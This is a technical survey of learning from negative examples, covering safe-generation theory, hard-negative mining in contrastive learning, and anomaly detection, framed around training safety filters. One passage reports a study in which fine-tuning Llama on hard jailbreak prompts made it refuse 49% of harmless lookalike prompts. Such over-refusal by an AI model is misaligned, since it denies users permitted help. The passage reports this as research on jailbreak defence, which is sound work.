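A developer usually has some negative examples as well as positive ones, but much less than a full labelling. *Safe Language Generation in the Limit* (Anastasopoulos, Ateniese and Kornaropoulos, 2026) models this with a desired language K and a harmful language H, which may overlap. An adversary shows the learner strings from both languages and labels each one as belonging to K or to H. Every member of each language eventually appears, but a string that belongs to both may appear with the label K long before it appears with the label H. The learner has to identify the safe language, which is K with everything in H removed.

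They proved, using integers in place of strings, that no learner can always do this. K is the set of all integers, although the learner must also consider some smaller sets. H contains zero and all the positive even numbers. It may also contain negative numbers, either all of them or an unbroken run from −1 down to some limit.

The adversary labels every integer as desired, one by one, and in between labels 0, 2, 4 and so on as harmful. So far the safe set appears to be the negative integers and the positive odd numbers. If the learner never guesses this set, the adversary continues this way forever and the learner fails. If the learner guesses it, the adversary then labels −1 as harmful, which changes the right answer.

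| Negative numbers labelled harmful so far | Safe set if there are no more |
|---|---|
| none | −1 and below, plus the positive odd numbers |
| −1 | −2 and below, plus the positive odd numbers |
| −1 and −2 | −3 and below, plus the positive odd numbers |
| all of them, eventually | the positive odd numbers |

The adversary does the same with −2, −3 and so on, each time waiting for the learner to catch up. If the learner ever fails to catch up, the adversary stops there, and the learner never gets the right answer. If it always catches up, every negative integer eventually turns out to be harmful. The safe set is then the positive odd numbers, and the learner has guessed wrongly infinitely many times.

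Anastasopoulos and colleagues attribute this to missing negative examples. Some strings may belong to neither language, so the learner never sees them labelled, and a partial set of negatives doesn't give it the power that Gold found in a full labelling. Their general setting allows such gaps, but the integer example has none, because K contains every integer and every unsafe integer eventually appears as harmful. The learner still never gets confirmation that any integer is safe, since −5 may appear as harmful even after it has been labelled "desired".

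Developers face the same difficulty when they take permitted examples from ordinary traffic. A request that has caused no trouble yet might still be harmful. It counts as a permitted example in Gold's sense only if a reviewer has correctly judged it to be permitted.

### Staying safe without finding the boundary

A chatbot only needs to produce safe output, which is easier than describing the whole safe set when there is no harmful language to avoid. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that for any countable list of infinite languages, a learner can eventually produce only new, valid strings from positive examples alone. When it can't tell whether the target is one language or a larger one that contains it, it can use strings from the smaller language, which are valid either way. However, its output may become less varied as it draws from an ever narrower part of the language.

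Adding a harmful language H removes this guarantee. Anastasopoulos and colleagues define safe generation as eventually producing only new strings that are in K and not in H. If K has only finitely many safe strings, or none, the learner must eventually output a special symbol instead. They proved that a method that always achieved this could also identify any language from positive examples, which Gold had shown is impossible in general.

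The proof uses the safe generator to compare candidate languages. To compare A with B, the learner treats A as the desired language and B as the harmful one. If no safe string exists, A must lie entirely inside B. The learner can then order the candidates that fit its examples by size and guess the smallest, which avoids the obstacle in Gold's setting. The result holds even if the generator may output anything when no safe string exists.

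A learner that can identify K and H separately may still be unable to generate safely, because it must also work out whether K contains anything outside H. No general procedure can do this, since it would also solve the halting problem, the unsolvable problem of determining whether a given computer program will ever stop. A learner that could look up whether K contains anything outside H, but couldn't identify the languages, would also fail in some cases. A learner with both abilities would succeed.

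Safe generation is also possible if every candidate for K has infinitely many strings outside every candidate for H. The learner can assume the smallest K and the largest H that fit the examples, and it will never run out of strings to output. The integer example meets this condition because every candidate for K contains all the positive odd numbers and no candidate for H contains any. A learner can therefore safely output positive odd numbers forever, but it will never output a negative number, even if all of them are safe. In a filter this would be over-blocking, and further examples might never correct it.

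The problem is also tractable when K and H have a finite overlap. The adversary must eventually list every harmful string in K, and the generator avoids strings it has already seen, so after some point it can't produce a harmful one. This amounts to a blocklist, so the learner doesn't need to generalize about harm.

Anastasopoulos and colleagues conclude from this that an overly broad definition of harm can make safe generation intractable, while narrow definitions are achievable. They suggest that a ban on all strings containing the word "bomb" should be easy to obey. Anyone can check for the word, but the ban would also block a history of the Second World War.

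### Worst cases and missing counts

None of these limit theorems gives a sample size. The adversary can delay an informative example indefinitely, as it does with the odd-length strings, so any fixed number could be too small. The learner also starts with only a list of equally plausible candidates, whereas a pretrained language model starts with a great deal of knowledge about the world. The misleading order of the examples is only part of the difficulty, though, since Karbasi and colleagues say that their results carry over to randomly generated data.

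For ordinary generation, where there is no harmful language, *Mistake-Bounded Language Generation* (Kleinberg, Peale and Reingold, 2026) gives a learner that produces at most log2 N invalid strings in total when it is given a finite list of N languages. For a list of 2^20 languages, the limit is 20 invalid strings.

The learner gives each language an initial weight of 1. It scores each string by the total weight of the languages that contain it, and always outputs the unseen string with the highest score. The adversary then reveals a valid string. The learner sets the weight of every language that doesn't contain the revealed string to zero, and doubles the weight of every language that contains it but not the learner's output. Because the output scored at least as high as the revealed string, these changes never increase the total weight of all languages, which starts at 2^20. Each mistake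 doubles the weight of the true language, which can't exceed that total, so the learner makes at most 20 mistakes.

A mistake bound limits how many mistakes the learner makes but not when it makes them. If two languages share exactly a million strings, the adversary can present all of those first and force the learner's one mistake at step 1,000,001.

Gold's learner has one advantage over a developer, because it eventually sees every member of the language, while a developer can't count on seeing every kind of misuse. Kleinberg and Wei (2025), in *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration*, consider an adversary that shows only an infinite part of the language. They point out that identifying the whole language is then no longer a meaningful goal, so they instead aim to find a set that contains everything the adversary shows and nothing outside the true language. A filter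 that blocked every kind of misuse in its examples and nothing else would meet that standard.

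## Are the hardest negatives the most useful?

An easy compromise between teacher-picked and random examples is to use the model being trained to find cases it currently gets wrong. Researchers have tested this idea most thoroughly in *contrastive learning*, which trains a neural network to place related items close together and unrelated items far apart.

The network turns each item, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that serve as coordinates. The similarity of two items is usually the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, which runs from −1 to 1. Each training step uses a *query*, a *positive* that belongs with it, and several *negatives* that don't. For a search engine, the query might be a question, the positive a passage that answers it, and the negatives other passages.

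A *hard negative* is a negative example that the network currently scores as similar to the query. It is like Winston's near miss, except that nobody has checked that it differs in only one way. For a break-in detector, which looks for forbidden requests, the hard negatives would be permitted requests that the network scores as similar to forbidden ones.

### How the loss divides its attention

Training adjusts the network to reduce a *loss*, a number that measures how badly it is doing. The standard loss in contrastive learning is InfoNCE:

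loss = −log [ e^(s⁺/τ) / (e^(s⁺/τ) + e^(s₁/τ) + … + e^(s_K/τ)) ]

Here s⁺ is the query's similarity to the positive, s₁ to s_K are its similarities to the K negatives, and τ is a setting called the *temperature*. The fraction is the probability that the network would pick the positive rather than one of the negatives.

Each training step pushes every negative away from the query, but some much harder than others. Wang and Liu (2020), in *Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss*, showed that a negative with similarity s to the query receives a share of the push proportional to e^(s/τ), where τ is the temperature. If three negatives have similarities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 and the temperature is 0.1, the exponentials are e^9, e^5 and e^1, or about 8,103, 148 and 2.7, so the shares are 98.2%, 1.8% and 0.03%. At a temperature of 1, the shares are a much more even 47%, 32% and 21%.

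The total push also shrinks when no hard negative is present. Suppose the positive has a similarity of 0.95. With all three negatives, the network gives them a combined probability of 38%, and the push is proportional to that probability. Without the hardest negative, the probability falls to 1.1%, and the network learns almost nothing from the step.

Wang and Liu also tried a simpler loss that pushes all negatives away equally. It did much worse, but it became competitive once they applied it only to the most similar negatives. But the network learned nothing useful when they used a loss that responds only to the single nearest negative, which is the loss InfoNCE approaches as the temperature falls to zero.

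### What random negatives miss

*Hard-negative mining* means searching a collection for negatives that score as similar to the query, instead of drawing them at random. The search can use keyword overlap or the network itself, in which case it is repeated as training goes on. *Negative Sampling Techniques in Information Retrieval* (Wischounig, Abdallah and Jatowt, 2026) compares results on MS MARCO, a large collection of web search questions. Each question scores 1 point if the first relevant passage is ranked first, half a point if it is ranked second, a third of a point if it is ranked third, and so on down to tenth place. The average score was 0.261 with random negatives, 0.299 with negatives mined by keyword and 0.330 with negatives mined repeatedly by the network during training.

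One explanation is that a random sample of wrong answers makes the task look easier than it is. Ideally, the network would compare the right answer with every wrong one, but that takes too much computation when there are millions. In *Understanding Hard Negatives in Noise Contrastive Estimation*, Zhang and Stratos (2021) treat training on a sample as an estimate of training on the full set and study how far off that estimate is on average.

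Suppose there are 1,000 possible answers. The network gives the right one a probability of 50%, one rival 49%, and the other 998 the remaining 1%. Four randomly chosen negatives will leave out the rival 99.6% of the time. The network then seems almost certain of the right answer and gets almost no correction, even though it rates the rival nearly as probable.

Zhang and Stratos proved that this bias disappears once the network's probabilities are correct, provided the negatives are drawn in proportion to those probabilities. Their proof doesn't cover random negatives. In a simulation with 1,000 labels and four negatives at a time, the loss with random negatives soon fell to near zero, while the loss with hard negatives stayed close to the full loss.

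They then tested *entity linking*, which matches a mention in a text to the right entry in an encyclopedia, using fictional worlds that the network hadn't seen in training. The right entry appeared among the top 64 results 81.80% of the time with random negatives and 84.87% with hard ones. Most of the improvement came from mentions whose wording overlapped little with the title of the right entry. In one passage, the word "destruction" referred to the sack of the city of Mournhold. The network trained on random negatives returned people and places named nearby in the text, while the one trained on hard negatives returned several violent events, including the right one. Matching words is enough to tell the right entry from random negatives, so a network trained on them doesn't have to learn anything better. The filter that blocks every mention of a password also relies only on matching words.

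### The hardest 5% and the hardest 0.1%

Cai, Frankle and colleagues (2020) removed some of the negatives during training to find out which ones matter, in *Are all negatives created equal in contrastive instance discrimination?* They used MoCo v2, a system that learns from unlabelled photographs. The query is an altered copy of a photograph, such as a crop, the positive is another altered copy of the same photograph, and the negatives are altered copies of other photographs. After training, they measured how well a simple classifier could use the network's output to name what was in each picture in ImageNet, a standard image collection.

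They ranked the negatives for each query by similarity. Training on only the hardest 5% came within 0.7 percentage points of the accuracy with all negatives. Training on only the next hardest 5% lost 15 points, and the 5% after that lost 47. The easiest 95% together fell about 5 points short. Easier negatives are therefore useful in large numbers, but a small group of hard ones can replace nearly all of them.

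Removing the hardest 0.1% of negatives, however, raised accuracy. Cai and colleagues could see why from ImageNet's class labels, which the network never used.

| Negatives removed | Accuracy at temperature 0.07 | Accuracy at temperature 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.78% | 67.48% |
| Hardest 0.1% | 66.25% | 67.64% |
| Those in the hardest 0.1% of the same class as the query | 66.43% | 67.67% |
| Those in the hardest 0.1% of a different class | 63.69% | 67.38% |
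| All of the same class as the query | 66.61% | 68.07% |

Many of the hardest negatives belonged to the same class as the query, such as another dog of the same breed. This report calls them *mislabelled negatives* because the literature's term, "false negatives", also means forbidden items that get through a filter. Pushing them away from the query trains the network to tell two beagles apart by their backgrounds. The harm was greater at the lower temperature, which puts more of the push on the hardest negatives.

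The fourth row of the table matters most for choosing examples. When Cai and colleagues removed only the hardest negatives that really were different, accuracy at the lower temperature fell by about a point. The harm therefore came from the wrong labels concentrated among the hardest negatives, not from difficulty itself.

### A dial for hardness

*Contrastive Learning with Hard Negative Samples* (Robinson, Chuang and colleagues, 2020) describes a method that lets the developer choose how hard the negatives should be. An item's chance of being drawn is proportional to how common it is, multiplied by e^(β × similarity). At β = 0, similarity makes no difference. For three equally common items with similarities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, a β of 5 gives chances of about 87%, 12% and 2%. As β grows without limit, the chance of drawing the hardest negative, the most similar item, approaches 100%.

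A good negative must be similar to the query but belong to a different class, and without labels nobody can guarantee that the classes differ. Robinson and colleagues therefore estimate how much of the negatives' effect comes from items of the query's own class, and subtract it. Suppose the exponential terms in the loss average 10 over all the drawn items and 40 over those of the query's class, which are a tenth of the items. The average over the genuine negatives, which belong to other classes, is then (10 − 0.1 × 40) / 0.9, or about 6.7.

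The figure of 40 is an estimate, because altered copies of the query are used in place of the rest of its class. Robinson and colleagues expect the remaining error to do more harm as β rises, since the items nearest the query are the most likely to share its class. The developer therefore has to weigh a stronger training signal against more wrong labels.

### Cleaning up the labels

Text search has the same problem on a larger scale. MS MARCO's labellers looked at a few passages for each question and marked the relevant ones. Developers then treated every other passage as a negative. Wischounig and colleagues cite an estimate that 70% of the top-ranked unlabelled passages are relevant.

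*Fixing Data That Hurts Performance* (Thakur, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used two OpenAI models to check the mined negatives in seven training sets. More than half of the MS MARCO questions had at least one mislabelled negative, compared with about 3% in a set built from scientific papers. *ARHN* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar check with Qwen3-32B, a model anyone can download. On average, the model relabelled 1.6 of each question's ten mined negatives as positives and dropped another 2.2 as ambiguous. One dropped passage, for a question about which drugs can cause an irregular heartbeat, described lithium as a possible cause.

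A simpler remedy is to discard, without any further check, any negative whose similarity to the query is at least 95% of the positive's. If the positive scores 0.80, this removes every negative that scores 0.76 or higher. *Nemotron ColEmbed V2* (2026) and *Fantastic (small) Retrievers and How to Train Them* (2025) both describe models trained with this threshold.

Choi and colleagues used the same small network, training sets and tests as Thakur and colleagues, so the remedies are directly comparable. The score is nDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a system puts relevant passages nearer the top of its first ten results.

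| Treatment of suspected mislabelled negatives | Checked by | Average score on 16 test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them in | nobody | 0.508 |
| Apply the 95% threshold | a similarity score | 0.511 |
| Delete the whole training example | GPT-4o | 0.506 |
| Delete only the suspect negatives | GPT-4o | 0.511 |
| Relabel them as positives | GPT-4o | 0.515 |
| Relabel the clear cases, delete the ambiguous ones | Qwen3-32B | 0.521 |
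| The same | Qwen3-8B | 0.501 |

The gains are small. Relabelling mislabelled negatives worked better than deleting them, presumably because they are unusual positives that the training set lacked. Most of the benefit came on subjects absent from the training data, where the best method raised the average from 0.425 to 0.446. The threshold helped only a little, and it discards real near misses along with mislabelled negatives.

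The last row shows that automatic checking can give worse results than no cleaning. The smaller model relabelled or dropped seven of every ten negatives. Even the better checkers agreed only moderately with people. GPT-4o scored 0.39 and Qwen3-32B 0.37 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

Some developers also mix in easier negatives. Li, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Recall Saturation*, trained a model to re-rank the results of a Chinese legal search engine. In early trials, using only the hardest negatives made training unstable, so they settled on about 50% hard, 30% medium and 20% easy. But their "easy" negatives still came from the top 300 search results, so most would be hard compared with a random legal document.

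### Writing hard negatives to order

A developer can also ask a language model to write hard negatives, which ought to avoid the labelling problem. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tried the obvious way of doing this in *When Hard Negatives Hurt*. Training on model-written negatives alone gave scores of almost zero on three of four search benchmarks. Mixing them with mined negatives gave worse results than using mined negatives alone on three of the four.

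The machine-written passages had a recognizable style, which was part of the problem. The network learned to detect that style and push those passages away, which reduced the loss without teaching it anything about relevance. Many of the passages were also vague or off the subject, so they weren't near misses.

Zhang and colleagues' better method has the language model list what a passage must contain to answer the question, then write a version that breaks one of those requirements. This is very close to Winston's lesson with the blocks. They combined it with a change to the training that makes style a less useful clue. On the benchmark where the naive mixture had done the most damage, the new method scored 59.02, compared with 56.75 for mined negatives alone and 53.16 for the naive mixture. Because the new method's score reflects both changes, it doesn't show how much breaking a single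 requirement contributed.

A developer runs the same risk when using a language model to write permitted near misses for a safety filter. If real attackers wrote the forbidden examples and a language model wrote all the permitted ones, the filter may just learn to tell the two writing styles apart.

### From search engines to forbidden categories

The same basic arithmetic applies to a filter that labels each request "forbidden" or "permitted". With the usual loss, the size of each correction equals the gap between the predicted probability and the label. A permitted request that the filter considers 90% likely to be forbidden therefore produces a correction 90 times as large as one it considers 1% likely. The filter learns the most per example from requests near the boundary or on the wrong side of it.

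Mining hard negatives from unreviewed traffic is dangerous, however. Suppose a million requests include 1,000 forbidden ones that nobody has labelled. A random sample of 1,000 "permitted" requests would contain about one of them. But if the filter's 1,000 highest-scoring requests include 500 of them, half of the mined negatives are mislabelled, and using them trains the filter to let forbidden requests through. A better filter would worsen the contamination because it would rank more of the forbidden requests near the top.

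Human review is of limited help, because people also disagree most about these requests. Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026), in *Paved with True Intents*, collected prompts to which a safety classifier had given a 35% to 65% probability of being harmful, and had people relabel them. The annotators' agreement with one another had a kappa of 0.55, and their labels matched the original dataset's for only 72% of the prompts. If a developer drew four examples from such prompts, the two sets of labels would agree on all four only about 27% of the time, assuming the disagreements are independent. Such errors do more damage in a handful of examples than in a training set of thousands, where correct labels can offset some of them.

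Some forbidden categories have no fact of the matter about what belongs in them, whereas there usually is one about whether two ImageNet photographs show the same breed of dog. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examines posts on the border between hate speech and merely offensive language. Among pairs of annotators who chose different labels, 73.1% highlighted largely the same words as their evidence, so they seem to have differed over where to draw the line. Three ways of training on these labels, including one that modelled each annotator separately, failed to recover accuracy on the borderline posts.

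The contrastive experiments also don't show whether the hardest negatives are the most useful when there are only a handful. MoCo v2 normally keeps 65,536 negatives, so even the hardest 5% is more than 3,000 per query. And Cai and colleagues measured how useful the network's output was for naming objects, which is quite different from avoiding a forbidden category.

Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, come closer because they select hard forbidden examples for a chatbot. They sampled 64 answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct to each of 5,000 jailbreak prompts and used three judge models to identify the harmful answers. They counted a prompt as harder the more often it got a harmful answer. They kept the 2,388 prompts that got harmful answers some of the time and fine-tuned the model on either the hardest half or a random half, pairing each prompt with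 one of the model's own safe answers. Both versions also trained on an equal number of harmless prompts written in the style of jailbreaks.

On new jailbreaks, the attack success rate fell from 11.5% to 7.9% after training on the random half and to 5.1% after training on the hardest half. But the model trained on the hardest half refused 49% of harmless prompts that looked like jailbreaks, compared with 30% for the model trained on the random half. A smaller model showed the same pattern. The model may have learned more about harm from the hard examples, or it may just have become more likely to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak. To find out which, Gupta and colleagues would have to compare the models at the same rate of over-refusal.

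Adding hard permitted examples does not reliably fix the problem either. In *PIDS-Bench* (2026), prompt-injection detectors retrained with up to 419 such examples still flagged too many harmless lookalikes from other sources.

Mining can also miss examples, because hardness depends on the model used to measure it. A filter trained on password guessing may give the SIM-card request a low score, and a search for high-scoring requests would then miss it.

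## Do a few known outliers help a detector catch kinds it has never seen?

A filter can block the SIM-card request without having been trained on anything about SIM cards if it learns what ordinary permitted requests look like and blocks whatever looks different. Factories often inspect products this way because nobody can list in advance every way a screw might be defective. Researchers call this approach *anomaly detection*. The permitted items are the *normal* data, and anything else is an *anomaly* or *outlier*.

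Most anomaly detectors train only on normal data, but a factory usually has a few defective screws it could also use, just as a developer has a few forbidden requests. Training on such examples nearly always helps a detector find more anomalies of the same kind. The effect on detecting other kinds is harder to predict and can be negative.

### The space without examples

*Open-set recognition* is classification in which some test items may belong to classes that were absent from training, and the system should reject those items. Walter Scheirer and colleagues gave the problem a formal definition in *Toward Open Set Recognition* (2012). A classifier assigns a label to every possible input, including inputs far from anything in its training set. Scheirer and colleagues call that distant region "open space", and they measure how much of it a classifier wrongly claims to know:

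open-space risk = (volume of open space the classifier accepts) / (total volume it accepts)

Suppose every possible request is a point on a disc of radius 10, and the permitted examples fill a circle of radius 1 that lies on one side of a straight line through the disc's center. A detector that accepts everything on that side of the line accepts an area of 50π. The examples fill only π of that area, so the open-space risk, which is the share of the accepted area outside the examples, is 49/50, or 98%. A detector that accepts only a circle of radius 1.2 around the examples accepts an area of 1.44π, of which 0.44π is open space, so its risk is about 31%.

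Both boundaries can fit the training data perfectly, so Scheirer and colleagues choose a boundary by minimizing a weighted sum of the training error and the open-space risk.

If the line separates permitted requests from password guessing, the SIM-card request could fall on either side. The circle almost certainly excludes that request, but it also excludes harmless requests on unfamiliar subjects.

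### A line or a sphere

Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues (2022), in *Exposing Outlier Exposure*, compared these two boundaries in neural networks that sort images. The network φ turns an image x into a list of numbers φ(x), which is a point in a space with many dimensions. An ordinary two-class classifier puts a flat boundary through that space and accepts everything on one side. A one-class method accepts only the points near a fixed centre. The version that Liznerski and colleagues propose, *hypersphere classification*, minimizes this loss over n training images:

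loss = (1/n) Σ [ yᵢ‖φ(xᵢ)‖² − (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − e^(−‖φ(xᵢ)‖²)) ]

Here yᵢ is 1 for a normal image and 0 for an outlier, and ‖φ(xᵢ)‖² is the squared distance from the centre, which is at zero. Only the first term applies to a normal image, and it grows with distance, so training pulls normal images towards the centre.

Only the second term applies to an outlier, and it pushes the outlier away. The term is 2.35 at a squared distance of 0.1, 0.46 at 1, and 0.02 at 4. An outlier that the network confuses with normal images therefore gets a strong push, while one already far away has almost no effect. After training, the squared distance serves as the anomaly score.

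Without outliers, the loss is the average squared distance of the normal images from the centre. A network could reduce that to zero by mapping every image to the centre, so methods that train only on normal data need a safeguard. Including outliers in training discourages this solution, because the loss then penalises mapping them close to the centre.

The sphere encloses the network's representations of the normal images. A new kind of anomaly falls outside it only if the network happens to map that kind away from them, and the loss doesn't guarantee this.

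### Random pictures as outliers

The outliers used in training can differ from those the detector will face. *Outlier exposure* means training a detector on normal data together with extra examples known not to be normal. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues named the technique in 2019, having noticed that the internet has a practically endless supply of pictures that are presumably not normal for any given task.

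In the standard test, one class of pictures in a collection, such as airplanes, is normal, and the other classes are anomalies. The detector trains on airplanes and on random pictures from a separate collection that contains none of the anomalous classes, so every anomaly in the test is of a kind absent from training.

The best earlier method used no outliers and had an average AUC of 91.6% on 30 ImageNet classes. With the full set of random outliers, Liznerski and colleagues got 97.7% from an ordinary classifier and 97.3% from hypersphere classification, so the shape of the boundary hardly mattered. About 256 random outliers were enough for the classifier to beat the earlier method.

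With fewer examples, the shape did matter. Hypersphere classification beat the classifier with fewer than 8 outliers on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes, and with fewer than about 32 on ImageNet and on a collection of bird species. On handwritten digits and small grey pictures of clothing, it did about as well with one outlier as with many, while the classifier needed many to compete.

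Liznerski and colleagues also searched for the best and worst single outlier for each normal class. Over ten ImageNet classes, hypersphere classification averaged an AUC of 79.3% with the best outlier, roughly what it achieved with 32 random outliers. The ordinary classifier averaged 75.5% with the best outlier and 26.3% with the worst, far below the 50% that guessing would give.

A developer couldn't expect to reach 79.3%, because the search chose each outlier by its score on the test anomalies. But the gap between the best and worst results shows how much the choice matters when there is only one example.

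The worst outliers often had colours similar to the normal pictures, which seems to contradict Winston's advice to teach with near misses. But Winston's program started with a list of relevant features and could identify which one had changed, while these networks started with no knowledge of images. If a single outlier has the same colours as the normal pictures, such a network may separate them by a detail that has nothing to do with airplanes.

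Random pictures were of little use for detecting subtle defects, since a network can tell a screw from a picture of a truck without learning anything about scratches. On MVTec AD, a collection of factory photographs whose anomalies include damaged screws, bottles and carpets, adding more random pictures made almost no difference. With the full set of random pictures, hypersphere classification reached about 70% and the classifier 66%, while the best method of the time, which used no outliers, reached about 99%.

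### When known anomalies make detection worse

Real anomalies would seem to be a better choice than random pictures. Ye, Chen and Zheng (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection*, tested what happens when they all come from one kind. They set each detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 5% of normal items, and then compared coverage. They call the difference in coverage between two detectors the *relative scoring bias*. For a detector with known anomalies and one without them, it is:

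relative scoring bias = coverage with known anomalies − coverage without them

A positive value means that the known anomalies helped. Ye and colleagues computed it separately for each kind of anomaly.

One of their tests used Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small grayscale pictures of clothing, with tops as the normal class. They trained one detector on 6,000 tops alone and others on the same tops plus known anomalies. The table gives the coverage of each kind.

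| Kind of anomaly | Tops only | 600 shirts added | 600 sneakers added | Half shirts, half sneakers added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shirt | 9% | 71% | 11% | 69% |
| Pullover | 13% | 90% | 13% | 90% |
| Coat | 14% | 92% | 13% | 91% |
| Dress | 17% | 24% | 16% | 23% |
| Bag | 49% | 38% | 80% | 63% |
| Trousers | 32% | 7% | 31% | 5% |
| Boot | 92% | 29% | 100% | 95% |
| Sandal | 30% | 26% | 99% | 92% |
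| Sneaker | 55% | 12% | 100% | 100% |

Adding shirts, which look very much like tops, to the known outliers raised coverage of pullovers by 77 percentage points and lowered coverage of boots by 63. Average coverage across the eight kinds the detector hadn't seen rose only from 38% to 40%, so a developer who checked only the average would have seen little change.

Sneakers look quite different from tops. Adding them as known outliers greatly improved the detector's coverage of other footwear and bags, but left its coverage of the remaining kinds about the same.

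A one-class boundary did not prevent the loss of coverage. The figures in the table come from Deep SAD. Hypersphere classification, a closely related method, did just as badly, with its coverage of boots falling to 27%. Ye and colleagues found that anomalies resembling the normal data changed the scores much more than dissimilar ones did. Telling shirts from tops takes fine detail, so the network probably reorganizes its features around that detail and no longer maps boots far from the centre.

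Ye and colleagues also tried detectors that compress and rebuild each image, then flag the ones they rebuild badly. Adding shirts to one of these detectors lowered its coverage of boots only from 98% to 90%, but lowered its coverage of trousers from 59% to 7%.

The same thing happened with recordings of misuse on a mobile phone network. A detector trained on normal signals alone caught 99% of two wideband attacks and almost none of two narrowband ones. Ye and colleagues then added 2,000 examples of one narrowband attack to the training data. The detector now caught 93% of the other narrowband attack, up from about 2%, but it caught only 38% and 50% of the two wideband attacks.

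These experiments used hundreds or thousands of known anomalies, and a handful might disturb the network less. But the damage would be harder to notice, because a developer can measure how well the detector catches a kind of anomaly only with labelled examples of that kind. Ye and colleagues calculated how many test items are enough to guarantee a reliable estimate of the bias. That number rises about a hundredfold when the share of anomalies in the test set falls to a tenth of what it was.

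### An accidental feature in common

Known anomalies can also mislead a detector when they all share an irrelevant feature, as the three requests about a former partner's email password do. Liznerski, Varshneya and colleagues (2024) created this problem deliberately in *Reimagining Anomalies*, using handwritten digits in seven colours. An image was normal if its digit was red or was a one, so a green seven was an anomaly. They trained a classifier to tell the normal images from anomalies that were all blue.

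The classifier's AUC was 75%. An otherwise similar classifier trained on letters in all seven colours reached 98%, although its training data included no anomalous digits.

The rule "blue and not a one" fits all of the first classifier's training data. If the classifier had learned exactly that rule, it would have caught every blue anomaly and done no better than chance on the other five colours, for an AUC of about 58%. It scored higher, so part of what it learned also applied to other colours.

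A second network, which alters an anomaly until the detector accepts it as normal, confirmed the problem. For the detector trained on coloured letters, it turned anomalies red or changed them into the digit one, which are the right corrections. For the detector trained on blue anomalies, the alterations made sense only when the anomaly was blue.

### Testing only on unseen kinds

*Catching Both Gray and Black Swans* (Ding, Pang and Shen, 2022) came closer to the situation of a developer with a handful of examples. In its "hard setting", the detector received one or ten examples from a single class of anomaly. Ding, Pang and Shen removed that class from the test, so every remaining anomaly was of an unseen kind. For carpets, the detector might receive ten examples of holes and then have to find cuts, stains, loose threads and bits of metal. They repeated the test with each class in turn as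 the known one.

The next table gives the average AUC on six collections. KDAD trains on normal images only. DevNet learns to give the known anomalies much higher scores than normal images. DRA, Ding and colleagues' own method, adds simulated anomalies and several other components.

| Collection | KDAD, no examples | DevNet, one | DevNet, ten | DRA, one | DRA, ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carpet | 77.9% | 76.7% | 84.7% | 90.1% | 93.5% |
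| Metal nuts | 73.4% | 85.5% | 96.5% | 93.2% | 94.5% |
| Woven fabric | 58.0% | 64.6% | 68.3% | 68.4% | 73.3% |
| Solar cells | 73.7% | 64.8% | 70.2% | 70.3% | 76.6% |
| Images from Mars rovers | 64.4% | 51.1% | 58.8% | 66.7% | 69.5% |
| Endoscopy images | 40.3% | 59.5% | 82.2% | 70.0% | 84.4% |

Known anomalies did not reliably help DevNet, which beat KDAD on three of the six collections with one example and on four with ten. DRA beat KDAD on five collections with one example and on all six with ten, though its lead on the Mars images and solar cells was only a few points.

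The choice of known class made a large difference. When the known carpet defect was a loose thread, DevNet reached an AUC of 91.2% on the other defects with one example and 97.2% with ten. When the known defect was a colour stain, it reached 71.6% with one example and 76.7% with ten. The test anomalies differ slightly between these two cases, but KDAD scored a little lower on the first set (75.0%) than on the second (78.7%), so the first set wasn't simply easier.

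### Simulating the missing kinds

DRA has four parts that share one network. The first learns from the known anomalies and the second from simulated ones. The third subtracts the average features of five normal images from those of the image under test and checks the difference for anything unusual. The fourth learns what normal images look like as a whole. The final score is the sum of the first three parts' scores minus the fourth's.

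Ding and colleagues tested these parts separately, with ten known anomalies each time. On carpets, the part that learns from known anomalies reached 78.8% by itself, hardly better than KDAD's 77.9% with no anomalies. Adding simulated anomalies raised this to 82.4%, and the full system reached 93.5%, so most of the improvement on unseen carpet defects came from the rest of the system.

On the endoscopy images, by contrast, using the known anomalies alone gave a score of 80.6%, about twice KDAD's. Adding the simulated ones lowered the score to 73.0%, but the full system reached 84.4%.

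To simulate a defect, the researchers usually cut a rectangle out of a normal image, changed its colours and pasted it back elsewhere. The result looks a bit like a flaw in a carpet, and in the full system this method reached an AUC of 93.5% on carpets, against 74.9% when photographs of other factory products served as the simulated anomalies. A pasted rectangle doesn't look much like diseased tissue, and on the endoscopy images the method reached only 75.1%, against 84.4% with pictures from a glaucoma dataset.

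Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Anomaly Heterogeneity Learning for Open-set Supervised Anomaly Detection*, tested models on unseen kinds of anomaly during training. They sorted the normal images into three groups and used them to build seven datasets, each split into a training part and a test part. The two parts contain different groups of normal images, different known anomalies and anomalies simulated in different ways, but if only one anomaly is known, it appears in both. A separate model learns from each training part. The final detector then adjusts its weights according to the errors those models make on the test parts, which favours features that work on anomalies the models haven't trained on.

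In the hard setting with ten examples, this raised DRA's AUC by 0.3 to 3.2 percentage points, depending on the collection. The gains are consistent, but choosing a good known anomaly rather than a bad one makes a much larger difference.

Zhu and colleagues also compared their method with PatchCore, a stronger detector that uses no anomalies. PatchCore stores the features of small patches from normal images and flags any patch that resembles none of them. The ten known anomalies came from random classes, so some of the test anomalies were of seen kinds, which should have favoured the method that used them. PatchCore still scored higher on two of the eight collections for which it had a score, with 99.2% against 97.0% on MVTec AD and 91.6% against 85.0% on the solar cells. Some of the apparent value of known anomalies in factory tests may therefore come from comparison with a weak baseline.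 On the endoscopy images, however, known anomalies made a large difference. The method that used ten of them scored 88.0%, while PatchCore scored 49.4%, no better than guessing.

Work on three-dimensional scans supports this view of factory defects. In *Open-Set Supervised 3D Anomaly Detection*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) scanned screws, washers and other parts from real production lines, covering five types of defect. Their detector keeps one store of features from normal parts and another from real and simulated defective parts. A point on a new part gets a high score if it is far from everything in the first store and close to something in the second.

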